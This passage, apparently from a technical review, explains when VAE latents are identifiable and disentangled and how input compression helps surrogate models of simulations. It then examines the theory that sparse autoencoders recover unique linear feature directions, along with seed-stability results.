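A latent is worth using only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than its penalty. With a linear encoder and decoder, this happens exactly when the variance along the latent's direction exceeds β. Suppose β = 0.01 and the data have variance 1 along some direction. Ignoring that direction gives an average loss of 0.5. The best active latent has σ = 0.1 and values of μ typically around 1, as in the second case above. It reduces the reconstruction term to 0.005 and adds a penalty of about 0.01 × 2.3 = 0.023, so the total loss falls to 0.028. If the variance were only 0.005, ignoring the direction would give a loss of 0.0025, and no active latent could do better.

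Latents that do not improve the VAE's objective settle at μ ≈ 0 and σ ≈ 1, and the decoder learns to ignore them because they contain only noise. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, checked how cleanly latents divide into active and inactive ones. They trained β-VAEs on five datasets and compared the actual penalty with a simplified formula that assumes a clean division. After a short initial phase, the two differed by less than 3% for the rest of training.

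The number of active latents can estimate the data's intrinsic dimension. Zheng, He and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that this estimate is correct under certain conditions. Suppose the data have d coordinates and lie on a manifold of dimension r, and a flexible VAE has at least r latents and also learns the decoder's noise variance γ. As γ shrinks, each data coordinate lowers the loss in proportion to log γ, but each active latent must become more precise, which raises the loss by the same amount. With exactly r active latents, the loss therefore falls in proportion to (d − r) log γ. More active latents would slow the fall. With fewer than r, the reconstruction error would not vanish, and because the loss divides that error by γ, it would grow without bound.

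The theorem assumes that the manifold can be smoothly flattened, which rules out the circle and the sphere. It also assumes a single manifold, because a plain VAE cannot use different numbers of latents for different kinds of input. It describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. In practice, the number of latents in use also depends on β, since a larger β switches off more of them.

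### Why latents need not match real factors

Even with the right number of latents, we may not know what they mean. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, give the example of teapot images generated from five numbers, three for colour and two for viewing angle. The intrinsic dimension is five, but a VAE with five active latents might have one that changes both the redness and the angle. A code is disentangled if each latent responds to one factor that generated the data and each factor has its own latent. Disentanglement is therefore a strong form of describability, in which each latent's description refers to a real cause of variation.

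Disentangled and entangled codes can fit the data equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews classical results showing that this problem is limited when the decoder is linear. If the factors are independent and Gaussian, any rotation of them (after scaling to equal variance) is also independent and Gaussian, so the original factors cannot be identified from the data. Non-Gaussian factors solve this. For example, two independent factors spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. An extreme value of one rotated coordinate then forces the other to be zero, so the two are no longer independent. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses such differences to find the original factors.

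With a nonlinear decoder, independence no longer determines the latents. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two variables x₁ and x₂, one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. Height and this percentile therefore form a lossless code with independent latents. But weight and the height percentile among people of equal weight form another such code. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the underlying factors.

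Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related result that applies directly to VAEs. For any prior with two or more independent latents, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. For a standard normal prior, f can be a rotation. For other priors, we can stretch each latent until it is normal, rotate, and undo the stretching. A decoder that first applies the inverse of f produces exactly the same data from completely entangled latents. No method can therefore identify which of the two sets of latents is the real one from the data alone, however much data there is.

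Disentanglement can still happen, but it depends on assumptions about the model and the data. To test how well such assumptions work in practice, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, covering six VAE variants designed for disentanglement, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Neither the reconstruction error nor any other score computed without the true factors reliably predicted which runs would be well disentangled, so a user without labels could get a disentangled code and be unable to tell.

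*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

### Conditions that remove the ambiguity

One remedy is to use side information. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) let the prior depend on a second observed variable, such as a class label or the time of a measurement, and assume that the latents are independent given this variable. To see why this helps, suppose that two factors have variances 1 and 4 in one class and 4 and 1 in another, equally large class. After a 45-degree rotation, their covariance is −1.5 in the first class and +1.5 in the second. These cancel when the classes are pooled, so the rotated latents are uncorrelated overall, but with the labels we can detect that they are dependent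 within each class.

Khemakhem and colleagues prove that with enough variation of this kind, the latents are unique except for their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each one. If the side information shifts only the means of the factors, the latents may still be linear mixtures of them. The result holds for almost any decoder that gives different outputs for different codes. But it requires the factors to be independent given the side information, which is hard to check when the factors are unknown.

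Another remedy is to restrict the decoder. In the classical case, the decoder is linear and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. Sparse autoencoders also have a linear decoder, though their uniqueness results rely on sparsity instead of independence. As with kernel PCA, however, a linear decoder gives up the compression advantage of a nonlinear one.

VAEs also have a built-in tendency that can favour one code over its rotations. The standard encoder adds independent noise to each latent, and this makes some rotations cheaper than others. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate it with a decoder that turns two latents into three outputs:

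(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y).

Noise in x and y adds an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², since 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². The penalty on precision roughly fixes the product σₓσᵧ, and the error is then smallest, at 24.5σₓσᵧ, when x has much less noise than y. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4σₓσᵧ. The rotated code is worse because both latents now matter about equally, so the VAE can no longer reduce precision on an unimportant one. The best rotation makes the effects of the two latents on the output exactly perpendicular, as in PCA.

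The same argument applies to a nonlinear decoder in a small region around each point, where the decoder is nearly linear. Rolínek and colleagues tested the argument by allowing the encoder to choose correlated noise as well. On dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes that vary in position, size and orientation, the average disentanglement score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. This is good evidence that the independent noise matters, although 0.33 is far from full disentanglement.

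Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, showed how much this alignment depends on the data. A β-VAE finds the real factors only if they match the local directions of largest variance. They trained a network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen to give an entangled code a lower loss than a disentangled one. The patterns depended only on the existing factors, so the factors stayed the same. On Shapes3D, a dataset of simple rendered scenes, the average disentanglement score of a β-VAE dropped from 0.60 to 0.09. Random noise of the same strength caused no such drop (0.66).

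A method that uses the order of images in time and has no variational encoder was unaffected, scoring 0.44 before and 0.47 after. But a VAE with a time-based prior, which in theory should identify the factors, fell from 0.53 to 0.13. So a proof of identifiability does not guarantee that a trained model relies on the assumptions in the proof.

### A test on simulated fluid flow

The true factors behind real data are usually unknown, but researchers can set them in a simulation. Jacobsen and Duraisamy simulated a fluid flowing through a porous square, from a source in one corner to a well in the opposite one. Two random parameters determined how easily the fluid could pass through each part of the square. Each sample recorded the pressure and two velocity components on a 65 × 65 grid, or 12,675 numbers in all. They trained the VAE on 512 samples without giving it the parameters, then compared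 its latents with the parameters. Because they set the number of latents to two, the experiment tested whether the VAE could find the right factors, but not whether it could determine how many there were.

When the parameters had the same standard normal distribution as the prior, some runs disentangled them almost perfectly and others not at all. Two VAEs that differed only in their starting weights reached losses of −9.50 and −9.42, but the first had one latent for each parameter, while the second mixed the parameters across its latents. For parameters with a different mean and variance, the standard VAE never disentangled them in many attempts, even though it reconstructed the flow accurately. Jacobsen and Duraisamy suspect that the weight on the penalty was too small for the noise to align the latents. A larger weight might have helped, but it would have reduced accuracy.

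They also tried learning the prior along with the rest of the model. The standard normal prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the codes does not change how well they match it. A learned prior can have a different shape along each axis, so some rotations match it better than others. With this change, the VAE did disentangle the shifted parameters. In a harder test with parameters from four separate clusters, the standard VAE failed in all 50 runs, and in five of them it switched off every latent and returned the average flow. With the learned prior, about half of the 50 runs succeeded, and the others typically ended up rotated by about 45 degrees.

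A few labels improved disentanglement more than any change to the prior. Disentanglement became consistently good when the researchers supplied the true parameters for roughly five samples, about 1% of the number the VAE saw without labels. With 3% to 8%, the codes were nearly identical from run to run. The training losses stayed about the same however many labels they used, so the labels made the latents more meaningful without noticeably affecting compression.

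## What compressing the inputs of simulation models has shown

Short codes can be used for prediction as well as reconstruction. Engineers compress the inputs of slow simulations to predict the outputs with less computation. Such a code has to keep whatever the output depends on, which may account for a small part of the inputs' variance.

### Surrogate models and short codes

A simulation's input may be a material property at every point of a grid, which can mean thousands of numbers. Engineers rarely know these numbers exactly, so they want to know how uncertain this makes the output. They could run the simulation on many random inputs, but this is often too slow. A single run of a car-crash model can take 18 hours, according to *Adaptive surrogates of crashworthiness models for multi-purpose engineering analyses accounting for uncertainty* (Rocas, García-González and colleagues, 2021).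 So engineers usually fit a fast formula, called a surrogate model, to a limited number of runs and use it in place of the simulation.

A surrogate is hard to fit when it has many inputs. A general polynomial of degree two has 525,825 coefficients with 1,024 inputs, but only 136 with 15. Luan, Bhaduri and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Probabilistic Modeling and Automated Machine Learning Framework*, had 250 runs for each of their two test cases, each taking about 15 minutes. That many runs could be enough to fit 136 coefficients but is far too few for 525,825.

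Kontolati, Loukrezis and colleagues (2022), in *A survey of unsupervised learning methods for high-dimensional uncertainty quantification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw random inputs and run the simulation on each.
2. Fit an encoder to the inputs, ignoring the outputs.
3. Fit a surrogate that predicts the outputs from the codes, and check it on runs that were not used for fitting.
4. Draw many new inputs (10,000 in one of their examples), encode them and apply the surrogate. The spread of the predictions estimates the uncertainty of the output.

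None of these steps needs a decoder, so kernel PCA's difficulties with pre-images do not matter here. Mixed latents need not make the surrogate less accurate either. Any quadratic polynomial in p and q is also a quadratic polynomial in p + q and p − q, so an ordinary least-squares fit of a quadratic makes the same predictions from either pair of latents. An accurate surrogate is therefore not evidence that the latents are disentangled.

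### Variance and relevance

Because the second step does not use the outputs, it can discard the information needed to predict them. Suppose two independent inputs have variances of 100 and 1, and the output equals the second input. PCA with one component keeps almost exactly the first input, which retains 99% of the variance but gives the surrogate almost no information about the output. A nonlinear autoencoder with one latent would also mostly encode the first input, because errors in that input add the most to the reconstruction loss.

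An encoder can also keep the relevant information in an awkward form. Scherding, Rigas and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven framework for input/output lookup tables reduction*, met both problems in simulations of air flowing at ten times the speed of sound. At every grid point and time step, the simulation looks up properties such as temperature and viscosity from six numbers that describe the state of the gas. They compressed these six numbers to two in four different ways:

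- PCA put some high-temperature and low-temperature states in the same place.
- An autoencoder separated them but squeezed the hottest states into a thin strip next to much cooler ones, so the surrogate would have to be extremely steep there.
- Partial least squares, a linear method that takes the outputs into account, improved on PCA but created an artificial jump.
- A nonlinear encoder trained to predict the outputs gave the hot states a region of their own, where temperature varied smoothly.

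A surrogate built on the last of these codes had smaller temperature errors than an equally large one built on all six inputs. With an added step that sorted the states into two clusters, it roughly halved the simulation's computing time. However, the comparison between the four encoders relies on plots of their codes. Scherding and colleagues measured errors for four models, none of which used PCA.

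Lataniotis, Marelli and Sudret (2020), in *Extending classical surrogate modelling to high dimensions through supervised dimensionality reduction*, choose the compression by the surrogate's error. An outer loop tries different settings of kernel PCA. For each setting, an inner loop fits a quick surrogate to the codes and computes its leave-one-out error. This is the total squared error when each run is predicted by a surrogate fitted to all the other runs, divided by the total squared deviation of the outputs from their mean. For the two types of surrogate they used, a shortcut gives this error from a single fit. They then fit a more careful surrogate to the code produced by the best settings found.

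The first test was the Sobol' function, a standard benchmark, with 20 independent inputs. All inputs have the same variance, so PCA favors no direction, as on the circle. But their importance differs greatly, with the first two accounting for about 89% of the output's variance. With 800 runs and six latents, the supervised method reached an error of 0.008 with a polynomial surrogate, almost 100 times lower than the unsupervised methods. Its error was ten times higher (0.083) with a Gaussian process, a surrogate that interpolates between runs, partly because the search used a simplified Gaussian process that led to poor settings. A supervised code can therefore depend on the surrogate used to choose it. On a network of 80 resistors, the supervised method's error was several orders of magnitude lower than the unsupervised methods' with both surrogates.

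The gain probably came from ignoring irrelevant inputs rather than from the encoder's nonlinearity. The best kernel in both tests was a Gaussian with a separate width for each input. A very large width makes the kernel insensitive to that input, so the search could exclude inputs that didn't matter. On the Sobol' function, each latent ended up strongly correlated with one of the important inputs. A linear encoder that selects inputs could do much the same, but Lataniotis and colleagues did not include one, so their tests don't separate the benefit of supervision from that of nonlinearity.

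Their third test was a heat-diffusion problem with 16,000 inputs, too many to fit a separate kernel width for each. The search selected a linear kernel, which makes kernel PCA equivalent to a rescaled PCA. With a polynomial surrogate, the result was only marginally better than with ordinary PCA. The input fields came from 30 random numbers, and heat diffusion smooths out fine detail, so the directions that PCA dropped mattered little.

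Whether PCA is good enough can also depend on the output being predicted. *Active learning-enabled multi-objective design of thermally conductive and mechanically compliant polymers* (2026) used PCA to compress numerical descriptions of polymers, which had worked for predicting thermal conductivity in earlier research. For bulk modulus, a measure of stiffness, the share of variance explained in cross-validation fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over successive rounds of data collection. With a neural encoder trained jointly with the surrogate, it stayed around 0.58. That encoder was both nonlinear and supervised, so this study doesn't separate the effects of nonlinearity and supervision either.

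Using outputs to guide the compression can also cause overfitting. UMAP is a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and its existing supervised version uses distances between outputs to decide which points are neighbours. *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods* (2026) warns that this may fit noise in the outputs. The modified version it proposes reduces this overfitting but still has limitations when the output is continuous.

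### Linear and nonlinear encoders compared

Kontolati and colleagues compared 13 encoders on three simulations, using the same type of polynomial surrogate with each. The encoders included PCA, kernel PCA, independent component analysis (ICA), autoencoders and locally linear embedding (LLE), which describes each point by its neighbours and looks for a short code that preserves those descriptions. They also tested Wasserstein autoencoders, which are related to VAEs, but did not test VAEs. Each error below is the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true output vector.

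| Simulation | Inputs | Training runs | Lowest error | Faster alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson equation in one dimension | 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.000028 (PCA) | none needed |
| Heat flow through a random material | 1,024 | 2,000 | 0.0330 (autoencoder) | 0.0395 (PCA) |
| Brusselator, an oscillating chemical reaction, with smooth starting fields | 784 | 800 | 0.0297 (LLE) | slightly higher (kernel PCA) |

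The Poisson problem suits PCA because its output is a linear function of its input. Solving it also means integrating the input twice, which almost erases the rapid fluctuations that PCA drops. Kernel PCA did equally well only because Kontolati and colleagues gave it a linear kernel here, which makes it the same as PCA.

On the heat problem, an autoencoder with 15 latents had about 16% lower error than PCA with 10 components. Those 10 components held less than 87% of the input variance, yet the error in the output was only about 4%, so much of the input variance evidently had little effect on the output. This is the opposite of the failure in the polymer study, which means reconstruction error is a poor guide to prediction in both directions.

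Kontolati and colleagues conclude that nonlinear methods do better on more complex problems, but the Brusselator results suggest that this depends on the kind of complexity. LLE was best on smooth starting fields, while PCA, kernel PCA and ICA did better on rougher ones, which vary in many more independent ways. A nonlinear encoder can exploit a curved, low-dimensional manifold, but it has little to exploit when the complexity comes from high intrinsic dimension.

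The nonlinear methods took 10 to 1,000 times as long as the linear ones, and the most complicated method took up to 10,000 times as long as the simplest. Once Kontolati and colleagues took time into account, PCA, kernel PCA and ICA often did better than the other methods, and they advise starting with simple methods. Speed matters less when the simulation itself is slow. At 18 hours per run, 800 training runs would take 600 days one after another, and even a slow encoder would add little to that. The number of runs a method needs then matters more than its speed. On the Brusselator, LLE and both types of autoencoder needed more runs than most other methods before their errors levelled off.

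More recent work supports the same conclusions, although much of it compresses the states of a simulation instead of its inputs. *Kernel manifolds* (2025) notes that autoencoders can be substantially more accurate than linear methods on such data. It also discusses methods that keep a linear encoder but add a nonlinear correction to the decoder. Their latents are as easy to trace as those of PCA, but their reconstructions can be curved. For turbulent flows, *A Priori Estimation of the Non-Linear Compression Potential* (2026) points out that a nonlinear method cannot improve on a linear one once there are enough linear components to span the data. With fewer latents, an improvement is possible in theory but hard to achieve in practice. Autoencoders had this difficulty in one of the flows at two and four latents, where nonlinear compression should be most useful.

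### Sensitivity analysis with latents

Engineers often want to know which inputs cause the uncertainty in the output, so that they can measure or control those inputs better. The standard measure is the Sobol' index,

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y),

the share of the variance of the output Y that would disappear, on average, if one knew the input Xᵢ. A total index also counts the interactions of Xᵢ with other inputs. As *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) explains, some polynomial surrogates give these indices directly from their coefficients. If the surrogate takes latents as its inputs, however, the indices belong to the latents. An engineer may learn that the third latent causes 40% of the uncertainty, but nobody can measure the third latent of a material more precisely.

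The indices can also change when the code is rotated. Let p and q be independent standard normal variables and let the output be p. The indices are 1 and 0 if the latents are p and q, but ½ and ½ if the latents are (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, although both codes contain the same information and predict the output perfectly. The usual interpretation of the indices as shares of variance also requires independent latents. Kontolati and colleagues treat their latents as independent and find that the predictions lose little accuracy, but this doesn't show that the indices are correct.

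To translate the results back, one can combine the encoder and surrogate into a single function of the physical inputs. If g is the surrogate, the effect of a small change in input xᵢ is

∂g/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂g/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ).

With PCA, the second factor is a fixed weight, so each latent has one map of how much every grid point contributes, whereas with a nonlinear encoder the map changes from one input to the next.

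Lataniotis and colleagues compute the rank correlation between each latent and each physical input, which measures how consistently one rises or falls with the other. They compare these correlations with the importance of the inputs. This worked well on the Sobol' function, where each latent matched one input. On the resistor network, when there were eight or more latents, some correlated with several resistors. Rank correlation also misses relationships that reverse direction. For instance, the component that separates the two rings has no rank correlation with either coordinate.

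Another option is to draw new physical inputs, run them through the encoder and surrogate, and compute Sobol' indices for the physical inputs directly, which avoids having to interpret the latents. But the values at neighbouring grid points usually vary together, so it makes little sense to assign a separate share of the variance to each point. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) computes one index for a whole input field. This index can show whether the material matters more than, for example, the temperature at the boundary, but not which part of the material matters.

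Interpretation is less of a problem when the latents describe the output. Rocas and colleagues used kernel PCA to compress the strain at 329 places in a metal part, but kept six physical inputs that described its hardness. Their indices therefore refer to quantities that a manufacturer can control. The output component still needs interpretation, and they map it back to a strain pattern by averaging the training samples, giving more weight to those with similar codes.

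Nonlinear latents can also be readable by design. *EnviroPiNet* (2025), a model of biological water filters, replaces eight variables with four dimensionless groups. Each group is a product of powers of the variables, so it is nonlinear but has a short formula that an engineer can read.

### The trade-off in precise form

These results support a more limited claim than "nonlinear encodings compress better but are harder to interpret". For a code with k latents, let L(k) be the error of the best linear encoder and N(k) the error of a nonlinear one, both measured on new data and for the same task. The trade-off then consists of a gain and a cost:

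- **Gain:** N(k) can be smaller than L(k) if the data lie near a curved manifold, k is smaller than the dimension of the flat space that the manifold spans, and there are enough data to train the encoder. The advantage shrinks as k grows and can reverse.
- **Cost:** the derivatives ∂zⱼ/∂xᵢ vary from point to point, so a latent is harder to trace unless it has a short formula.

A test of the gain on a neural network's activations should compare codes of equal length, counting only the active latents for a sparse autoencoder. The error should include the change in the network's output when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, because a direction with little variance may still affect later layers. A fair comparison also has to supervise both encoders or neither.

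Any loss of interpretability needs a separate test. Tracing a latent to individual neurons explains little anyway, so it matters more whether nonlinear latents are also harder to describe, less likely to recur across training runs, or less useful for steering.

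## The view that features are sparse linear directions

A nonlinear code can be shorter than a linear one only if the data lie near a curved manifold. The linear representation hypothesis implies that activations have a different shape. If each activation is a sum of at most K of M feature directions, then the activations built from any particular K directions fill a flat K-dimensional region. The full set of activations consists of many such regions, one for each combination of directions that occurs. The K strengths vary freely within a region, so a continuous code needs at least K numbers to describe its points, and a linear decoder can reconstruct them exactly from K. A nonlinear decoder would therefore not shorten the code, and a linear decoder has the advantage that each latent adds the same direction on every input.

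The trade-off mostly disappears if features are sparse linear directions and SAEs find the right ones. Peng and colleagues make the most complete case for both claims in their atomic theory, which derives testable predictions about SAEs from a single postulate.

### The postulate

The postulate is the linear representation hypothesis in matrix form: every activation equals Az, where the columns of A are the M feature directions, scaled to length one, and z lists their strengths. No strength is negative, and at most K differ from zero. Peng and colleagues call the directions atoms. An SAE's decoder has atoms too, so "true atoms" below means the network's own directions. The matrix must also satisfy a restricted isometry condition,

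‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

This condition makes sparse codes recoverable. If two codes z and z′, each with at most K nonzero entries, produce the same activation, then their difference has at most 2K nonzero entries and A maps it to zero. The condition then gives 0 ≥ γ‖z − z′‖, so the codes must be equal. When K is at least 2, the condition rules out, for example, a true atom that is a scaled sum of two others, because the same activation could be produced by either that atom or the other two. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability if the number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of M, so a network can have far more true atoms than dimensions. The condition does not guarantee that a linear probe can read the code. Garg and colleagues showed that linear probing requires many more dimensions.

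### Why only one efficient dictionary fits

Even if the codes are recoverable, a different set of directions might describe the same activations equally well. Peng and colleagues use an example about words to explain why this is unlikely. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. Describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. The vocabulary would also be no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk". Since words can only add to a description, describing a sidewalk without a tree would require a third word.

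Their first theorem makes this precise. It assumes that the network uses every combination of K true atoms, with strengths varied enough to fill out the corresponding flat piece. The theorem then compares A with any other dictionary that reproduces all activations exactly and satisfies the restricted isometry condition:

- No such dictionary has a description length below K.
- One with M directions and description length K is the same as A, apart from the order of the directions.
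- One with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

If K is 64, for instance, saving even one direction means that some activation needs 128.

The first two parts have a short proof. Because the strengths fill out each flat piece, some set of directions in the rival dictionary must span the piece, which takes at least K directions. If it takes exactly K, the two dictionaries have the same flat pieces. Two pieces that share a single true atom meet in a line along that atom, so the rival dictionary must also contain that atom. The proof of the third part is longer and pairs each true atom with a direction in the rival dictionary.

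General nonlinear codes have no such uniqueness, since the decoder can undo any invertible recoding of the latents. Requiring a linear decoder is not enough to make the code unique, because PCA codes can be rotated without changing the reconstruction. Sparsity rules out rotations, because rotating a code with one active latent usually gives a code with several. This works only if the true atoms occur in enough different combinations. If trees and sidewalks always appeared together in fixed proportions, a single atom for both would give a sparser code than separate atoms.

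Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, had already proved uniqueness for dictionaries of a fixed size and sparsity, and *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extended such results to noisy data. The new theorem also covers dictionaries of other sizes. All of these results assume sparse data, whereas SAEs learn from internet data, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* points out. The theorem therefore shows that true atoms would be unique if they existed, but it cannot show that they exist.

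### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than M, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that true atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all true atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m latents recovers every true atom for which

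pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger SAEs recover the same common atoms and add rarer ones.

The guarantee requires that the SAE use the correct K, that its error be within a constant factor of the best possible, and that no true atom always appear with another. It is also weak, because if the probabilities fall off as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as the square root of m. An SAE must then be four times as large to guarantee twice as many atoms. In simulations with known atoms, SAEs recovered far more than the guaranteed number.

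### Three tests

If there were no true atoms, an SAE would divide up the activations to suit its size and training data. Larger SAEs would replace broad features with narrower ones, SAEs trained on different texts would share few directions, and a broad feature that disappeared at one size would not return at a larger one. Peng and colleagues found the first of these patterns in k-means, a clustering method, where all the clusters shrank as the number of clusters increased. Larger SAEs instead kept about as many broad features as small ones and added narrow ones.

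Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, then matched the atoms of different SAEs one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance matches should be very rare.

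| SAE size | Found in all larger SAEs, Gemini | Found in all larger SAEs, Nemotron | Found in an SAE of the same size with another seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents recurred in all five larger ones. When Peng and colleagues matched latents by when they were active instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The share was lower at 32,768 latents, even though atoms there had to recur in only two larger SAEs. The number of recurring atoms still rose with SAE size, from 303 to 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, as the recovery principle predicts.

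It is hard to say whether 70% is high, because C is unknown and the theory therefore predicts only "many". As a rough benchmark, 94% to 96% of latents recurred in all larger SAEs in the simulations, which had 4,096 true atoms, eight active at a time, and used a stricter threshold of 0.8 on the similarity of the latents' activity. Embeddings presumably have many more true atoms, and their K is unknown, so some shortfall is expected. But part of each embedding may also not fit the postulate.

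The second test compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, for example with and without Wikipedia content. Pairs of SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, while pairs of PCA dictionaries shared at most 15%. The low PCA overlap shows that similar data do not automatically produce similar directions. However, PCA is an easy baseline to beat here, because nearly equal variances leave its directions poorly determined, as on the circle. The atoms that SAEs shared also tended to be those that were common in both collections, as the recovery principle predicts.

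For the third test, Peng and colleagues labelled words by their first one or two letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each label, they found the single latent that best detected it. At every level of these hierarchies, average accuracy was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents, so the largest SAEs did not lose broad categories as they gained narrow ones.

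### Feature splitting and the choice of sparsity

Earlier studies had suggested that they would. In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In the related problem of absorption, the broad latent remains but does not activate on inputs that a narrow latent covers. For example, a latent for words starting with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. If features can always be split further, there is no set of indivisible features to find.

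Peng and colleagues explain splitting with three true atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". In their example, every text about a cat activates "pet" and "cat", and every text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog". An SAE with one latent for these texts learns a mixture of all three atoms, which is active for every pet. With two latents, it learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so neither latent is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, so one latent is again active for every pet.

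Their results for words starting with "a" follow this pattern. The table gives the share of words with each prefix that activated the latent for "a":

| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

However, the largest SAE also had 128 active latents per input, while the two smaller ones had 32. When Peng and colleagues gave every SAE 128 active latents, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. So splitting is not inevitable, but the broad latent may have returned because of the extra active latents rather than the larger size.

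In the pet example, if "pet" and "cat" always have equal strengths, the two-latent dictionary is exact, smaller and sparser than the three true atoms, so the SAE's training objective doesn't favor a separate "pet" latent. The theorem for hierarchies avoids this by assuming that the strengths of parent and child vary separately. It still guarantees only that the SAE identifies when each feature is active, not the feature's direction, because part of the parent's direction can move into the child's without changing the reconstruction.

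Researchers disagree more sharply about which SAEs contain the basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first and found that latents in large SAEs often break down into combinations of latents from a smaller one. Peng and colleagues instead describe latents in small SAEs as mixtures of those in a large one. These accounts can both be true if the large SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied were still at the "pet + cat" stage. In that case, related latents should overlap less in a large enough SAE. Among latents for prefixes starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though the number of active latents also doubled.

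Recurrence also depends on the chosen sparsity. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the share of atoms in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE that recurred in all larger SAEs fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. The theory requires the correct sparsity, K, but nobody knows K for a real model. This makes the theory harder to refute, because one can blame a poor result on the wrong K.

### Different seeds, different features

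If a network has one set of true atoms, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. At 32,768 latents, the Gemini SAEs shared only 54.5% of their atoms across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose found a 42% overlap between SAEs of the same size on Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they trained nine SAEs, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Many of these latents had good descriptions, so they were not simply failures. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

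The recovery principle allows for some disagreement, because it guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms. More common latents should therefore be more likely to recur. In the larger embedding SAEs, how common a latent was predicted fairly well whether it recurred. A randomly chosen recurring latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-recurring one 80% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

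The same relationship is much weaker in a language model. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70m. As a predictor of stability, how often a latent was active scored only 61%, compared with 82% for neighbour crowding, the average similarity of an atom to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Atoms in crowded regions were more likely to recur, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The atomic theory does not explain this, and the restricted isometry condition suggests that crowded atoms should be harder to tell apart.

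Gerasimov and colleagues show that the unstable latents matter less to the model. In their GPT-2 SAEs, removing a set of unstable latents damaged next-word prediction far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They also simulated a possible cause by placing 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so this arrangement violates the restricted isometry condition. If the same thing happens in GPT-2, the postulate holds for only part of what the network stores.

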